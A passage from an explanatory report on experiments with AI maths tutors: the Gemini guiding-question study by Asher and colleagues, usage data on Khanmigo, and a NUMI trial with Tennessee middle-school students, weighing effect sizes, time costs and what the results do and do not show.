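|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct equation only | 41% | 66% | 46% | 6.8 minutes |
| General explanation | 48% | 64% | 41% | 6.8 minutes |
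| Explanation of the participant's mistake added | 42% | 60% | 36% | 7.3 minutes |
| Guiding questions | 54% | 66% | 42% | 13.3 minutes |

Adding an explanation of the participant's own mistake didn't raise scores. On the harder versions, scores were about 6 points lower than with the general explanation alone, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval calculated from the published figures runs from a loss of about 16 points to a gain of about 4, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible. Asher and colleagues point out that the personal explanation was added to the general one. It may have repeated information the participants already had, or given them too much to read. The experiment doesn't show how well a personal explanation would work by itself.

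Participants who answered guiding questions scored 9 points higher on the harder versions than the average of the two explanation groups. This is 0.24 standard deviations, or about a quarter of the typical spread in scores. The researchers had predicted no benefit, so they were less likely to be looking for a favourable result. But the difference only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.048). The lead over the general explanation alone was 6 points, which could be due to chance with groups of 100. The questions gave no advantage on the other two problems.

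Participants who were asked guiding questions also took almost twice as long. The other groups might have caught up if they had spent the extra six minutes on more practice problems. Asher and colleagues expect guiding questions to keep their advantage for people with large gaps in their knowledge, but they haven't tested this. Despite the longer session, participants who were asked guiding questions found it less frustrating and more interesting than those who received explanations.

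In the chat, participants had to try again after a mistake, and the tutor broke the problem into smaller parts and used an encouraging tone. Any of these changes could have produced the gain. A program could provide some of them without a language model, for example by asking pre-written questions until the participant gets the equation right.

### How much reasoning the tutor needed

Gemini already had the correct equation and the general explanation when it generated its questions, but it still had to interpret what each participant had done. A published chat about the dog daycare shows how much this mattered at different moments.

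The participant began with *x* + 2*y* = 500. Gemini asked for the total length of fence if there were no gate. That question would suit almost any wrong answer, so a tutor could ask it without knowing why this one was wrong. The participant replied with 2*x* + 2*y* = 500 but then removed a whole side for the gate and returned to *x* + 2*y* = 500. This time Gemini needed to know why the answer was wrong. It asked whether the gate took up the entire side or only 10 feet of it, and the participant found the correct equation. A tutor that had mistaken this for an algebra error would probably have asked a much less useful question.

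Participants reached a correct equation in 131 of the 206 chats that followed a mistake (64%). In the other 75, Gemini may have asked a poor question, or the participant may have been stuck whatever it asked. No one reviewed Gemini's messages before participants saw them, but Asher and colleagues measured whether participants recovered, not how often Gemini was wrong.

Participants who resolved more of their mistakes in the chat did better on the harder versions, even after the researchers accounted for how many problems they had solved on the first attempt. Each resolved mistake was associated with a score 0.41 standard deviations higher. The result fits the idea that success after a mistake helps people learn, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people who understood more found it easier to resolve their mistakes.

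The results resemble those from simulated students, who recovered about equally well whether the tutor's prompt contained a right or wrong diagnosis. Results from real adults are better evidence, but Asher and colleagues didn't vary the accuracy of Gemini's diagnosis. Their experiment shows that telling people exactly what they did wrong may add little, but not that the tutor can do without an accurate diagnosis.

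It is also unclear how much of the tutor's hidden reasoning is necessary. Each reply cost about one cent, and Asher and colleagues estimate that turning off Gemini's thinking would have cut the cost by about 80%. They suggest testing whether Gemini could tutor as well with thinking turned off. If learners did equally well, much of the reasoning would be an unnecessary expense on problems like these, where the tutor already has the answer.

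### Help that students don't use

Better reasoning by an AI tutor can help only the students who see its replies. In the experiment with the fences, the chat began automatically after every attempt, whereas most AI tutors respond only when the student asks a question.

Asher and colleagues summarise a two-year trial of Khanmigo in 18 middle schools by Oreopoulos and Low (2026). Nearly every student tried Khanmigo, but the median student used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes. Only 14.5% of students' messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. A tutor that sees little or no student work has less chance to make or correct a reasoning error.

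These figures limit what more accurate reasoning could achieve in such a setting. Suppose Khanmigo made a reasoning error in 10% (a hypothetical figure) of the sessions where a student used it after a mistake. For a student who used it in 17% of sessions with mistakes, eliminating those errors would change only 1.7% of sessions with mistakes. Doubling the number of sessions in which the student used the tutor would affect another 17%.

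A larger experiment by Oreopoulos and colleagues also placed help close to the mistake. In March 2026, more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee practised mathematics on the NUMI platform. Some had an AI tutor beside each exercise, and others did not. In both groups, some students had to get three questions in a row right before moving on. This rule was meant to give them a reason to understand the help, because copying one answer would not get them through the next question.

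Students with the AI tutor were more likely to get their next attempt right after a mistake and needed fewer attempts to recover, but they worked more slowly and completed fewer questions. On a test about a week later, the clearest sign of learning was among students who had to get three answers in a row right during practice. In this group, those with the AI tutor scored about 3 points higher on the first type of exercise they had practised, a marginally significant gain, but no higher on the corresponding exercise they hadn't practised.

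The rule alone didn't clearly improve results on the later test, even though it made students practise more. The AI tutor seems to have helped most when students had both a reason to use it and another problem to solve afterwards. The experiment didn't compare more and less accurate versions of the tutor, so it can't show how much of the gain depended on correct reasoning. Khan Academy's test of a newer model for checking the mathematics came closer to answering this, but the model's effect on students' next answers was too uncertain to settle the question.
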